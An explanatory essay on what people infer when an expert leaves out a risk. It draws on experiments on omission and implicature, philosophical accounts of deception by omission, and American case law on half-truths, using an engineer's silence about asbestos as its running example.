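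1. If every seller kept the report hidden, buyers would expect the average bill and take £15,000 off the price. Sellers with bills of £0 or £10,000 would get a better price by showing their reports, so they do.
2. That leaves hidden reports with bills of £20,000 and £30,000. Buyers now take off £25,000, so sellers with a £20,000 bill show their reports too.
3. Only sellers with a £30,000 bill have nothing to gain by showing theirs. A buyer who sees no report should expect to pay £30,000.

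Economists call this unravelling, and it depends on buyers being sure that the seller has a report. If half the sellers had never commissioned one, buyers couldn't tell whether a silent seller was hiding bad news or had no report. They would expect a silent seller's flat to need about £18,300 of repairs, so sellers with a £20,000 bill would do better to keep quiet.

It also depends on buyers following the reasoning through. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts when withholding is profitable. Without repeated feedback, many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough when told nothing.

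How much the informed players withheld was closely related to what they thought the other players would do. Their silence worked because, on average, they were right. An article on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

The finding about feedback is discouraging for home buyers and renovators, because they have little opportunity to learn how far to trust an expert's silence. People buy a flat or remove a wall only a few times in their lives, and may not find out for decades that someone should have warned them about the dust.

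### Telling an adviser from a seller

An adviser's silence is reassuring if the adviser speaks up about problems and otherwise doesn't bother. A seller does the opposite, advertising good news and keeping quiet about bad. Suppose the person selling the flat has had the plaster tested, always hides a bad result and shows a clean one four times out of five. Starting from the same 10% risk, the buyer should draw very different conclusions from each person's failure to mention asbestos:

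| Who leaves asbestos out | Chance of silence if there is asbestos | Chance of silence if there is none | Chance of asbestos after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer likely to think it relevant | 27.1% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Engineer who probably has only load in mind | 83.8% | 100% | 8.5% |
| Passer-by who knows nothing about the flat | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Seller with a test result | 100% | 20% | 35.7% |

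Honesty alone doesn't put someone in the top row. A surveyor who tries to list every hazard, including those that turned out to be absent, is as honest as anyone. If this surveyor mentions asbestos 90% of the time when it is there and gives the all-clear 95% of the time when it isn't, a report that does neither raises the risk from 10% to about 18%. The risk rises because the surveyor leaves asbestos out twice as often when it is there (10% of the time) as when it isn't (5%), even if the most likely explanation for the silence is an oversight.

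An adviser can also have an interest in the client's decision. Suppose the engineer's relative hopes to get the demolition work, and the engineer's willingness to mention asbestos drops from 0.9 to 0.3. With knowledge and relevance still at 0.9, the chance of asbestos after silence is about 7.8%, so the silence is still slightly reassuring. But an engineer who wants the job to go ahead may also be eager to pass on good news. If the engineer would mention clean plaster half the time, the chance of asbestos after silence rises to about 14%. An owner who doesn't know about the relative will still interpret the silence as if the engineer were disinterested.

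## Do people draw this inference in experiments?

Researchers have tested parts of the owner's reasoning in simpler situations. Some have examined whether adults allow for what a speaker doesn't know. Others have watched children play with a toy after a teacher showed them one of its functions, or have given adults a list of faults with half the entries missing. In a large study of news headlines, only some of the false ones carried a warning. None of these experiments has an adult ask an expert for advice and get an answer that leaves out a danger, so applying the results to the owner of the flat takes some guesswork.

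### Allowing for what the speaker has seen

If listeners rely on the competence assumption, they should conclude less from an omission when they know the speaker hasn't seen everything. Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller (2013) tested this with an online betting task, described in *The Cost of the Epistemic Step*. A speaker said they had looked at either two or all three of a set of letters, and that some of them had cheques inside. Participants then bet on how many of the three contained a cheque.

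When the speaker had looked at all three letters, people bet much less on three cheques than on two, presumably because a speaker who had found three would have said "all". When the speaker had looked at only two, their bets on two and on three didn't differ. A speaker who has left a letter unopened can't know whether to say "all", so listeners can't learn anything from its absence. Goodman and Stuhlmüller had proposed a mathematical model of listeners that predicts this pattern, and *Scalar Implicature is Sensitive to Contextual Alternatives* (Zhang, Bergen and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simple extension of the model predicts it too.

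Bergen and Grodner (2012) got a similar result by timing people as they read. Readers were less likely to take "some" to mean "not all" if they thought the speaker had only partial knowledge. But Dieuleveut and colleagues, who asked people to check sentences against pictures, found some support for a rival view, that "not all" can come from the grammar of a sentence with "some" in it, without any reasoning about what the speaker knows.

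The dispute probably matters less to the owner than to linguists. "Yes, it carries no load" contains no word like "some" that could grammatically imply anything about asbestos, so any conclusion the owner draws about the plaster must come from what they expected the engineer to mention.

People can draw such conclusions even without words. In a study by Kampa and Papafragou, which *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* describes, a "sender" had painted a picture to show which of two boxes they had seen. Each box held a pumpkin and a penguin, but in one, something blocked the sender's view of the pumpkin. When the picture showed only a penguin, adults and children inferred that the sender had seen the box with the blocked view. A sender who could see the pumpkin would have done better to paint it.

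There was a pumpkin in both boxes, so the participants couldn't have concluded from the picture that there was no pumpkin. They concluded only that the sender hadn't seen one. This is like the weaker of the owner's two conclusions, that the engineer isn't certain there is asbestos. The participants had no reason to conclude more, because they knew where the sender's view was blocked. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's participants also knew exactly what the speaker had looked at. The owner has to guess what the engineer looked at, and these experiments didn't measure how well people guess that.

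### When listeners make excuses for the speaker

People also consider whether a speaker was able to say more. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, describe an experiment by Fairchild and colleagues (2020) in which a speaker looked in a refrigerator and said, "there are bananas and apples," without mentioning the pears. In written explanations, participants attributed the omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often for a non-native speaker of English as for a native one. This doesn't mean that most participants thought the non-native speaker was unable to mention the pears.

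Fairchild and Papafragou (2018) asked native English speakers to rate how much sense sentences made, including "some people have noses with two nostrils", which is true but oddly weak. The raters were more forgiving of such sentences when a short biography presented the writer as a non-native speaker. In a further experiment, both writers had moved from China, and the raters made allowances only for the one with a strong accent. They seem to have been responding to the writer's command of English rather than nationality.

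Listeners may even stop drawing an inference altogether. Someone who hears "pick up the tall cup" normally looks for a tall cup with a short one beside it, because the word "tall" would otherwise add little. Grodner and Sedivy (2011) tracked people's eyes as they followed instructions like this. One speaker had no special introduction. The experimenters said the other had an impairment that causes language and social problems, and this speaker also mislabelled objects and kept adding unnecessary detail. Listeners made the usual inference with the first speaker but showed no sign of it with the second.

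In each case, the listeners had a clue that the speaker's choice of words might not mean much, but a fluent engineer with a good reputation gives no such clue. An owner might be safer with an engineer who spoke halting English, because the owner would be more likely to blame the language for a missing warning and ask again. But these experiments tested only how people allow for trouble with language, which is a different kind of inability from not knowing about plaster.

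### Teachers who show only one thing

A teacher is more like an expert than someone reporting on letters or fruit, because the pupil depends on the teacher to choose what is worth knowing. Children seem to be sensitive to that choice. In a word-learning experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, a teacher applied a new word to three identical objects. The children could take this to mean that the word covered only objects exactly like those, because they could assume the teacher would have included a different object if the word had covered it. If the children had picked the three objects themselves, they treated the similarity as a coincidence and used the word more broadly.

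In the best-known study of how such assumptions can limit learning, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) gave children a toy that did several things. Children who had watched a teacher demonstrate one function explored the others less than children who hadn't had a lesson. The children who saw the demonstration seem to have assumed it was complete, much as the owner assumes the engineer's answer is.

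Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated three of the original conditions in Hungary and added two. They tested 148 children aged four to six with a new toy that had four functions: a button that squeaked, a switch that turned on lights, a rope that pulled a ladybird up a tube, and a periscope with a turtle at the end. Some children watched an adult demonstrate one function and heard, "This is how this toy can be played with!" For others, the adult broke off right after the demonstration, claiming to have forgotten to finish something. In the new conditions, children found a function themselves, and the adult then either just praised them or also said the same sentence about the toy. Another 20 children just played with it.

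All the children then had the toy to themselves for up to ten minutes. These are the averages for the four main groups, each of 32 children:

| What happened first | Different actions tried | Other functions found | Share of playtime on the first function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult demonstrated it as the way to play | 4.44 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Adult demonstrated it, then broke off | 6.16 | 1.34 | 29% |
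| Child found it, adult called it the way to play | 5.75 | 1.09 | 53% |
| Child found it, adult only gave praise | 6.09 | 1.03 | 43% |

Children who had received the full lesson tried fewer kinds of action than children in the other three groups, a statistically reliable difference. They also found fewer of the remaining functions, but that difference did not meet the stricter threshold Zsoldos and Király had set because they were making two comparisons. All four groups played for about five minutes on average, so the taught children were no less interested in the toy. These results support part of the original finding, but they hardly suggest that a lesson stops children from exploring.

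The interrupted demonstration is the most useful comparison for the owner's case. The children saw the same function, but the adult left before finishing, so they had less reason to think they had seen everything worth seeing. Similarly, if the engineer said "it carries no load" and then hurried out to take a phone call, the owner might well wonder what the engineer had been about to say next.

Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can go together, because children who found a function themselves kept exploring even after the adult called it the way to play. Another possible explanation is that a child who found the squeaker by accident knows the adult didn't select it from everything the toy could do, and so can infer less from what the adult left out. But the discovery groups may have contained keener explorers from the start, because Zsoldos and Király replaced ten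 children in those groups who wouldn't explore the toy or couldn't find a function, compared with five in the demonstration groups who were too passive.

Children can also object to an incomplete lesson. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026) describes work by Hyowon Gweon and colleagues (2014) in which six- and seven-year-olds gave a teacher lower ratings for demonstrating only one of a toy's several functions. Even four-year-olds can rate such teachers lower if the task gives them enough help. But the children in these experiments already knew what the toy could do, so they could compare the lesson with it. The owner is more like a child who has never seen the toy.

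Bernard and colleagues studied whom children trust when they can't check what they're told. In the first study, 225 children aged about 4 to 11 heard two animal puppets explain made-up words. One puppet said things like "a dibleur is a dibleur", which has to be true but is no help. The other said that a dibleur is a bird, which might have been false. Children as young as four preferred to learn from the second puppet, and switched to the first only when the second made claims they could tell were wrong. In the other study, 159 children judged that speakers who gave more information also knew more.

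If adults are similar, a long explanation of how the joists run and where the roof's weight goes could make the engineer's silence about the plaster more reassuring, even though the explanation had nothing to do with asbestos. The same habit could also protect the owner from an engineer who said too little, since a bare "yes" shows less knowledge and the owner might be less reassured by the silence that followed.

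### Lists with something missing

The engineer mentioned no hazards, but many experts mention some and leave out others. By Groenendijk and Stokhof's formula, an owner who asks about the risks and hears only "dust and noise" will take the list as complete. But hearing the list might also remind the owner that building work can be dangerous.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how people respond to incomplete lists. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to sort the things that could go wrong into branches. The full tree had six named branches of reasons why a car might not start, including the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and mischief, and a seventh for all other problems. One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees missing three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 delays caused by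 a car failing to start belonged to each branch they saw.

Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't change how often cars fail for that reason, so students should have counted the missing problems under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) later reported the study's figures for a tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other". With the three branches gone, that share should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Students assigned roughly 30 of every 100 failures to the remaining branches when they should have put them under "other".

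This happened even though the instructions said that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility. A second study repeated the result. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought cars were less likely to fail to start in the first place, which is closer to false reassurance.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as other people. But in the later *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by a shortened tree than people who knew less, although they still didn't adjust enough. Knowing about a fault may protect people only partly if they have to remember it unprompted.

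It isn't obvious that these people were drawing an inference from omission. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility:

- Availability: people don't think of the missing faults, because nothing on the page reminds them.
- Ambiguity: people think of a missing fault but file it under a branch that is still there. A bad spark plug could reasonably count as one of the "other engine problems".
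- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important.

Only the credibility explanation involves the owner's inference. Ambiguity is fairly harmless, since the person hasn't forgotten the spark plug and has only put it elsewhere in the tree. Ambiguity also can't easily explain why people who saw a shortened tree expected fewer failures overall. Slovic and colleagues favour availability and describe what was missing from the tree as "effectively out of mind".

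If availability is the main cause, the owner might feel safe because they picture fewer dangers when deciding whether to buy a sledgehammer, without ever reasoning about what the engineer would have said. An owner who never thinks of asbestos won't estimate how likely the engineer was to mention it, and knowing that the engineer looked only at the load may not help either. The two causes could also work together, because a person who trusts an answer has less reason to search their memory for what it left out.

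### Headlines without a warning

The headline study shows more clearly that people can infer something from a missing warning. After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began marking some false news stories as disputed by fact-checkers. Fact-checkers couldn't check every false story, so many had no mark. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, suspected that readers would take a missing mark as a sign that a story had passed a check.

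Pennycook and colleagues recruited 5,271 participants for their first study through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried Facebook's warning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. When some headlines carried warnings, the average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without one, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. These increases were reliable but tiny, about a third as large as the warning's effect. The researchers thought that many participants might not have noticed or understood the warnings.

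The second study used a warning that was hard to miss, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all of whom sometimes shared political content, said which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. Half of the headlines were true. One group saw no stamps. Another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third group also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones.

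| Stamps in use | Unstamped headlines that were true | Would share an unstamped false headline | Would share an unstamped true headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 32 (50%) | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| "FALSE" only | 16 of 20 (80%) | 36.2% | 44.5% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 4 of 8 (50%) | 26.9% | 35.2% |

It was reasonable for people in the "FALSE"-only group to trust unstamped headlines more. With 12 false headlines marked, four in five of the rest were true, compared with half when there were no stamps. Pennycook and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to show that a careful reader who thinks fact-checkers may have looked at a headline should become more confident in it if it has no warning. But the same reasoning also makes readers more confident in the four false headlines the checkers missed.

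Once "TRUE" stamps were in use as well, an unstamped headline was as likely to be false as true, and the extra trust disappeared. We would expect this if people were reasoning about what the checkers would have marked, and it is hard to explain by forgetfulness. Participants in this group were also a little less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps, though the missing stamps gave them no reason to be. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that people weigh more than accuracy when they decide what to share. The sharing choices in the study were also hypothetical.

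Warnings on only some false headlines can therefore do harm overall. In the "FALSE"-only group, a stamp cut the share of people willing to share a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, to 16.1%, but willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 points. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if checkers catch fewer than a third of false headlines, the warnings will increase the spread of false news. They add that the effect may be weaker if readers believe most headlines go unchecked.

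The calculation would be different for an engineer, because hazards aren't equally dangerous and an owner may hear only one or two warnings. A warning about dust could still do more harm than good if it led the owner to buy a cheap paper mask and stop wondering about the plaster.

The researchers also asked participants what they thought a missing stamp meant. In the "FALSE"-only group, 38.3% said that unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, although the instructions had told them that a headline would have no stamp if it was true or if nobody had checked it. When headlines could also be stamped "TRUE", 16.0% gave that answer.

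## Is leaving out a risk deception, or only unhelpfulness?

If the owner knocks down the wall, breathes the dust and then learns about the asbestos, they will probably feel deceived. The engineer may reply that every word was true and that nobody asked about the plaster. Philosophers define deception in several ways, and the engineer deceived the owner under some definitions but not others.

On most definitions, the engineer didn't lie, because lying means stating something you believe to be false, and the engineer believed, correctly, that the wall carried no load. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains that so-called lies of omission aren't lies on the traditional definition, because a person who leaves something out makes no statement about it. Silence can be a lie if people have agreed beforehand what it will mean. In *People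 v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror stayed silent and kept his hand down when questioned. The court treated this as answering "no", which made him guilty of perjury. If the owner had told the engineer, "Say nothing if the plaster is safe," the engineer's silence would also have been a statement.

But people can deceive without lying. In *Lying and omissions*, Fallis holds that half-truths and other deceptive omissions can be as common, misleading and dangerous as outright lies.

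### Causing a false belief or letting one stand

In *The intent to deceive* (1977), Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan sorted deceptions by what happens to the victim's beliefs. The victim may gain a false belief, keep one they would otherwise have given up, lose a true belief, or fail to gain one. The deceiver commits deception by commission if they cause any of these outcomes, and deception by omission if they allow it to happen.

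How to classify the engineer's answer depends on what the owner thought beforehand. If the owner was worried about asbestos in the plaster and the "yes" settled the worry, the engineer caused a false belief. If the owner already believed the plaster had none, the engineer let a false belief stand. If the owner had never thought about asbestos, they may have no false belief about it, and the engineer has only failed to give them a true one.

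Some philosophers deny that keeping someone ignorant is deception, because they think deceiving a person means making or keeping them mistaken. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, but they aren't mistaken unless they think it is somewhere else, such as Riga. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, also distinguishes deception from preventing people from acquiring true beliefs.

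An omission can be dangerous, and the person responsible badly at fault, without anyone having been deceived. An owner who has never thought about the roof tiles has no opinion about them, so the engineer doesn't deceive the owner by failing to mention a loose tile, even though that tile could kill the owner.

On Chisholm and Feehan's broadest definition, a person deceives someone by causing or allowing any of the four changes, whether they mean to or not. By this definition, a person who lets a friend remain unaware of an earthquake abroad deceives the friend, and the engineer deceives the owner by not mentioning last night's football score. Anyone who accepts this definition needs some other way to decide which deceptions are wrong.

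### Does a duty to inform make silence deceptive?

In his 2010 book *Lying and Deception*, Thomas Carson defined deception more narrowly, as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one believes to be false or doesn't believe to be true. The last condition covers people who have no opinion either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of Michael, who has no opinion about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe. If the bridge turns out to be dangerous, Michael has deceived her, even though he never believed he was telling her anything false. By the same reasoning, an engineer who has no idea what is in the plaster, but wants the owner to think it is clean, deceives the owner if it isn't.

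Carson says that withholding information isn't always deception, but can be when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. He imagines a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money and doesn't mention it. He says she has deceived the client by intentionally causing them to believe that they can't save any more tax. An engineer who knows about the asbestos, and whose job includes warning clients about hazards in the work, would be in the same position.

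James Edwin Mahon, in his review of *Lying and Deception* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, isn't convinced that a tax adviser deceives her client by leaving out an exemption the client expected to hear about. She does if she intends the client to believe something false, but the client's expectation doesn't show that she intends this. She might know about the exemption and simply not want to fill in another form.

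One of Carson's other examples seems to support Mahon. A witness to a murder is afraid the defendant will kill him, so he testifies that he didn't see the defendant do it. Carson says this witness doesn't intend to deceive anyone. He has to give false testimony to save his life, but he doesn't need anyone to believe it, so any deception is a side effect. If that is right, the lazy tax adviser doesn't intend to deceive her client either, since she would avoid the paperwork whatever the client believed.

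Carson's claims about the witness and about every silent tax adviser seem hard to reconcile. A duty to inform makes the adviser's silence a more serious failing and makes the client more likely to draw the wrong conclusion from it, but it doesn't show what the adviser was trying to achieve.

### Four engineers with the same answer

Four engineers could all say, "Yes, it carries no load," about a wall that contains asbestos, and all leave the owner believing that the plaster is clean:

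- The first intends the owner to believe it. This engineer knows about the asbestos and keeps quiet so that a relative will get the demolition work.
- The second foresees it. This engineer also knows about the asbestos and realises that the owner will take the answer as an all-clear, but is late for another appointment and doesn't want to start a long conversation.
- The third should have foreseen it. This engineer knows that plaster of that age often contains asbestos, but never stops to think what the owner will do next.
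- The fourth couldn't have foreseen it. The owner had said that a surveyor had already tested the plaster, and neither of them knew that the surveyor had tested the wrong wall.

We can tell the first two apart by asking what would happen if the owner discovered the truth that afternoon. The discovery would ruin the first engineer's plan, while the second engineer would be happy about it, and perhaps relieved.

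| The engineer and the false belief | Chisholm and Feehan's broadest definition | Carson's definition | Usual name for the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends it | Deception | Deception | Deceit |
| Foresees it | Deception | Deception only if breaking a duty to inform is enough | Recklessness |
| Should have foreseen it | Deception | Misleading | Negligence |
| Could not have foreseen it | Deception | Misleading | None, only bad luck |

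The philosopher Jennifer Saul agrees with Carson that deception has to be intentional. Philosophers who take this view use "mislead" for causing a false belief, intentionally or not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Steffi innocently misleads Paul by telling him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. It seems harsh to say that Steffi deceived him, and just as harsh to say the same of the fourth engineer.

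The second engineer is the hardest to classify. If deception requires intent, this engineer hasn't deceived the owner, but "unhelpful" is much too mild for someone who lets a client breathe asbestos to save ten minutes. Most people would probably think the second engineer nearly as bad as the first. If so, the owner has a serious complaint whether or not the omission counts as deception.

Looking at how people come to spread falsehoods helps with the case of the third engineer. Saul (2023) discusses the false claim that masks reduce oxygen by up to 60%. Someone who writes this knowing it is false is lying, while someone who passes it on unknowingly may be guilty of what Saul calls negligent falsehood, if they should know better or know to check. Her examples include politicians, journalists and medical professionals, but she allows that an ordinary member of the public may not be negligent.

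The third engineer said nothing false, so Saul's term doesn't strictly apply, but her reason for treating professionals differently seems to. A neighbour who didn't think of asbestos before saying the wall could come out would have made an understandable mistake, but an engineer has the training to think of it. Courts deal with this kind of fault mainly through the law of negligence, which doesn't require them to decide whether anyone was deceived.

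### Is misleading any better than lying?

The first engineer might feel some pride in not having lied. Saul thinks this is a mistake. In one of her examples, a dying woman wants to know how her son is. Her doctor saw him the day before, when he was well, but has since learned that he died. To spare the woman, the doctor could lie and say, "He's fine," or mislead her by saying, "I saw him yesterday and he was fine."

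Webber (2023) summarises Saul's argument that the choice between lying and misleading has no moral importance in itself. The liar and the misleader can have the same intention and bring about the same result, and both rely on the ordinary rules of conversation. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), Saul concludes that, except in certain very special contexts, someone who feels the need to deceive might as well lie, though she admits that she still prefers to mislead. On her view, the first engineer would have done no worse by telling the owner that the plaster contained no asbestos.

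Clea Rees thinks misleading is generally worse than lying. She argues that a liar exploits the listener's trust in what the speaker says, while a misleader also exploits their trust in what the speaker implies. Webber disagrees with Saul and Rees and thinks we should generally treat lying as worse. In his earlier paper *Liar!* (2013), he argued that liars damage their credibility in everything they communicate, while people who mislead damage it only in what they imply.

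If Webber is right about credibility, an owner who finds out what the first engineer did could still believe what the engineer says but should stop drawing conclusions from what the engineer leaves out. That wouldn't help much if the owner doesn't know which questions to ask, and it would have limited use in practice because few people would hire this engineer again.

All three compare two ways of deceiving someone on purpose, so their arguments don't settle how much we should blame an engineer who forgot about the plaster.

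### The case for blaming the asker

The engineer can make a good case for limited responsibility. The owner chose the question, got a correct answer, and could have asked whether there was anything else to worry about. Every answer also leaves out almost everything that is true. If experts were responsible for whatever people concluded from their omissions, they would have good reason to refuse quick questions, and owners would have to pay for a full survey to find out whether a wall was holding up the ceiling.

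Another consideration is that the owner made the inference. A character in the dialogue *The Snakish Cunning of the Saints* says that when he merely deceives people, he lets them believe something false and leaves them to make the error, but when he lies, he is directly responsible for the error. Some linguists hold a milder version of this view. Anne Reboul, for example, argues that listeners share responsibility for implicatures because they have to infer them.

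The owner can reply that the engineer invited them to rely on the answer. People consult experts because they can't judge the matter themselves, and an owner who has never heard of asbestos can't ask about it. The owner also couldn't tell that anything was missing, and an engineer who knew about the asbestos could have mentioned it in a sentence. On AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, one philosopher contrasts lawyers and agents, whose clients expect them to disclose relevant information, with enemy soldiers, who have no right to expect the truth from each other. Consulting an engineer is more like consulting a lawyer or agent.

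Every answer leaves out almost everything, so the engineer can't be expected to mention every fact. Most omissions mislead nobody. The owner isn't harmed, for example, by not hearing when the engineer's firm was founded. But the owner will misread silence about a few facts, and an engineer who knows there is asbestos in the wall can hardly fail to see that the asbestos is one of them.

The case for limited responsibility is strongest for the lease. The owner signed it, presumably has a copy, and has no particular reason to think the engineer has read it. The case is much weaker for the asbestos, because the engineer knows more than the owner about both the danger and the work. For the tiles, the argument about inviting reliance gives little support to either side, since the question had nothing to do with the roof. The engineer should mention them, as any passer-by should, because doing so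 might save someone's life.

### How people judge omissions

In studies, people tend to judge speakers more leniently for omissions and implications than for false statements. Steven McCornack argued in his 1992 information manipulation theory, which builds on Grice's maxims, that speakers can mislead people by withholding relevant information, saying something false, changing the subject or being vague, as long as the listener doesn't notice. Most earlier researchers had instructed participants either to lie or to tell the truth. McCornack instead put people in situations that had led others to lie and asked what they would say. They typically mixed truth with falsehood.

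In tests by McCornack, Timothy Levine and others, people judged messages more deceptive when the speaker said something false, left information out, was vague or was irrelevant, and they judged falsehoods the most deceptive. In a later study in Hong Kong, people considered only the false and irrelevant messages deceptive. Whether an owner feels deceived by an omission may therefore depend partly on how much people around them expect a speaker to volunteer.

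Scott Jacobs and colleagues objected in 1996 that McCornack had described how speakers break Grice's maxims without addressing how they create deceptive implicatures. In the engineer's case, saying too little wouldn't mislead an owner who could see that it was too little. The owner is misled by assuming that the engineer has followed the maxim of Quantity and said enough.

People also judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts outside conversation. Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron (1991) described a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another the opponent orders it unprompted and the player says nothing. Although the player wanted the same result in both versions, participants often rated the silence as less immoral. Those who did tended to believe that an omission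 doesn't cause the harm that follows it.

The engineer is somewhere between the two tennis players. The asbestos would have endangered the owner even if they had never met, but the engineer answered the owner's question. The case is more like one in which the opponent asks, "Is the dressing any good?" and the player replies, "Yes, delicious."

Experiments on implied falsehoods are closer to this case. Hall and Mazzarella (2023), in *Pragmatic inference, levels of meaning and speaker accountability*, asked participants to choose which of two informants to trust after both had been wrong. Speakers lost more trust by communicating a falsehood explicitly than by implying it. In one of the paper's examples, a job candidate asked about her statistical skills truthfully says that she attended a year-long data analysis course, but doesn't mention that she failed all the assessments.

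In their second study, which involved deceptive speakers, participants held speakers more accountable when the listener had to complete the sentence than when the listener added to a sentence that was already complete. "This glue isn't strong enough" is incomplete until the listener works out what the glue isn't strong enough for. "I'm going to the cinema" is complete, even if the listener takes it to mean tonight.

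"It carries no load" is complete without mentioning plaster. Going by these results, people would probably judge the engineer less harshly for letting the owner infer that there was no asbestos than for saying so. The engineer would also find it easier to deny responsibility by insisting that the answer wasn't about asbestos, just as the doctor who told the dying woman, "I saw him yesterday and he was fine," could later insist on having said nothing about today.

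Still, people don't always excuse such speakers. Hall and Mazzarella cite work by Alex Wiegmann and colleagues in which participants were willing to call some false implicatures lies, even though they could have said that the speaker had only misled someone. Other studies have given less clear results. Participants in studies of omissions also know what the speaker left out, while the owner doesn't, and nobody can judge an omission deceptive without knowing that.

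### Half-truths in American law

Under American law, a person dealing with a stranger can often keep quiet. In *Goldfinger v. Doherty* (1934), the New York Appellate Term noted that judges had ordinarily limited the duty to speak to cases where one party had a special position of trust or where the contract required disclosure. But it also noted that suppressing part of the truth can make a true statement false in effect. Lawyers call such a statement a half-truth. Someone who chooses to speak about a subject may therefore have to say enough to keep their words from misleading.

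In the best-known example, the New York Court of Appeals (1931) decided a dispute over a plot of land in Queens. The contract mentioned two streets that were on the city's official map but didn't exist yet, each of which would take some land from the edge of the plot if the city opened it. It didn't mention a third planned street, Rutledge Street, which would have cut the plot roughly in half. The buyer, who wanted to build a factory there, found the third street in the records, refused to complete the purchase and sued to get the down payment back.

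The buyer won the dispute over the down payment. In *Junius Construction Corp. v. Cohen*, Cardozo left open whether the seller had to mention any planned streets. But once the seller undertook to mention them, the seller "could not fairly stop half way" by listing the two unimportant ones and omitting the important one. Naming only two implied that no others mattered. The same reasoning is behind the "smallest set" in Groenendijk and Stokhof's formula.

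Two details of the case bear on the engineer. The seller lost even though Rutledge Street was on the same official map as the other two, where the buyer could have found it. It also didn't matter whether the seller's silence was innocent or deceitful, because even an innocent misrepresentation let the buyer withdraw. The four grades of fault don't matter much when the remedy is to cancel the deal and return the money. They matter more to an owner who has already breathed the dust and wants compensation, because cancelling a deal can't undo the exposure.

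Courts elsewhere have ruled similarly. In *Kannavos v. Annino* (1969), the sellers advertised a house as rented apartments without mentioning that zoning rules didn't allow apartments there. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court let the buyer undo the sale even though he could have looked up the rules, and held that half-truths "may be as actionable as whole lies."

### What an opinion implies about its basis

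The engineer's answer is also an opinion, and the US Supreme Court considered opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. After the federal government accused it of taking kickbacks, pension funds that had bought its shares sued. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead people about its basis. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, reasonable investors may assume it has consulted a lawyer, and the statement could mislead them if it hasn't.

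An unqualified "yes" from an engineer similarly suggests that the engineer has done what engineers normally do before answering. If the engineer only glanced at the wall from the doorway, the owner could call the answer misleading even if the engineer sincerely believed it. Whether the "yes" also suggests that the engineer considered the plaster depends on what a reasonable client would expect an engineer to check. The Court added that an opinion isn't misleading merely because the speaker didn't mention a known fact on the other side. Reasonable people understand that experts often weigh conflicting facts.

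### When expecting to be told isn't enough

Investors made almost the same argument as the owner of the flat in a later US Supreme Court case, *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids, including a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016, the International Maritime Organization adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the new limit in its public offering documents. In 2018, it announced that customers were using less of its storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell by about 41%.

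A federal rule required companies to report known trends likely to affect their income. The investors argued that they didn't need to point to a specific misleading statement. They reasoned that investors know companies have to report such trends, so a report that doesn't mention one implies that there isn't one.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this. The investors had sued under an anti-fraud rule that prohibits leaving out facts needed to make "statements made" not misleading, so the omission has to make some statement misleading. The Court distinguished a half-truth from a pure omission, in which a speaker says nothing in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. In its example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he says nothing about it.

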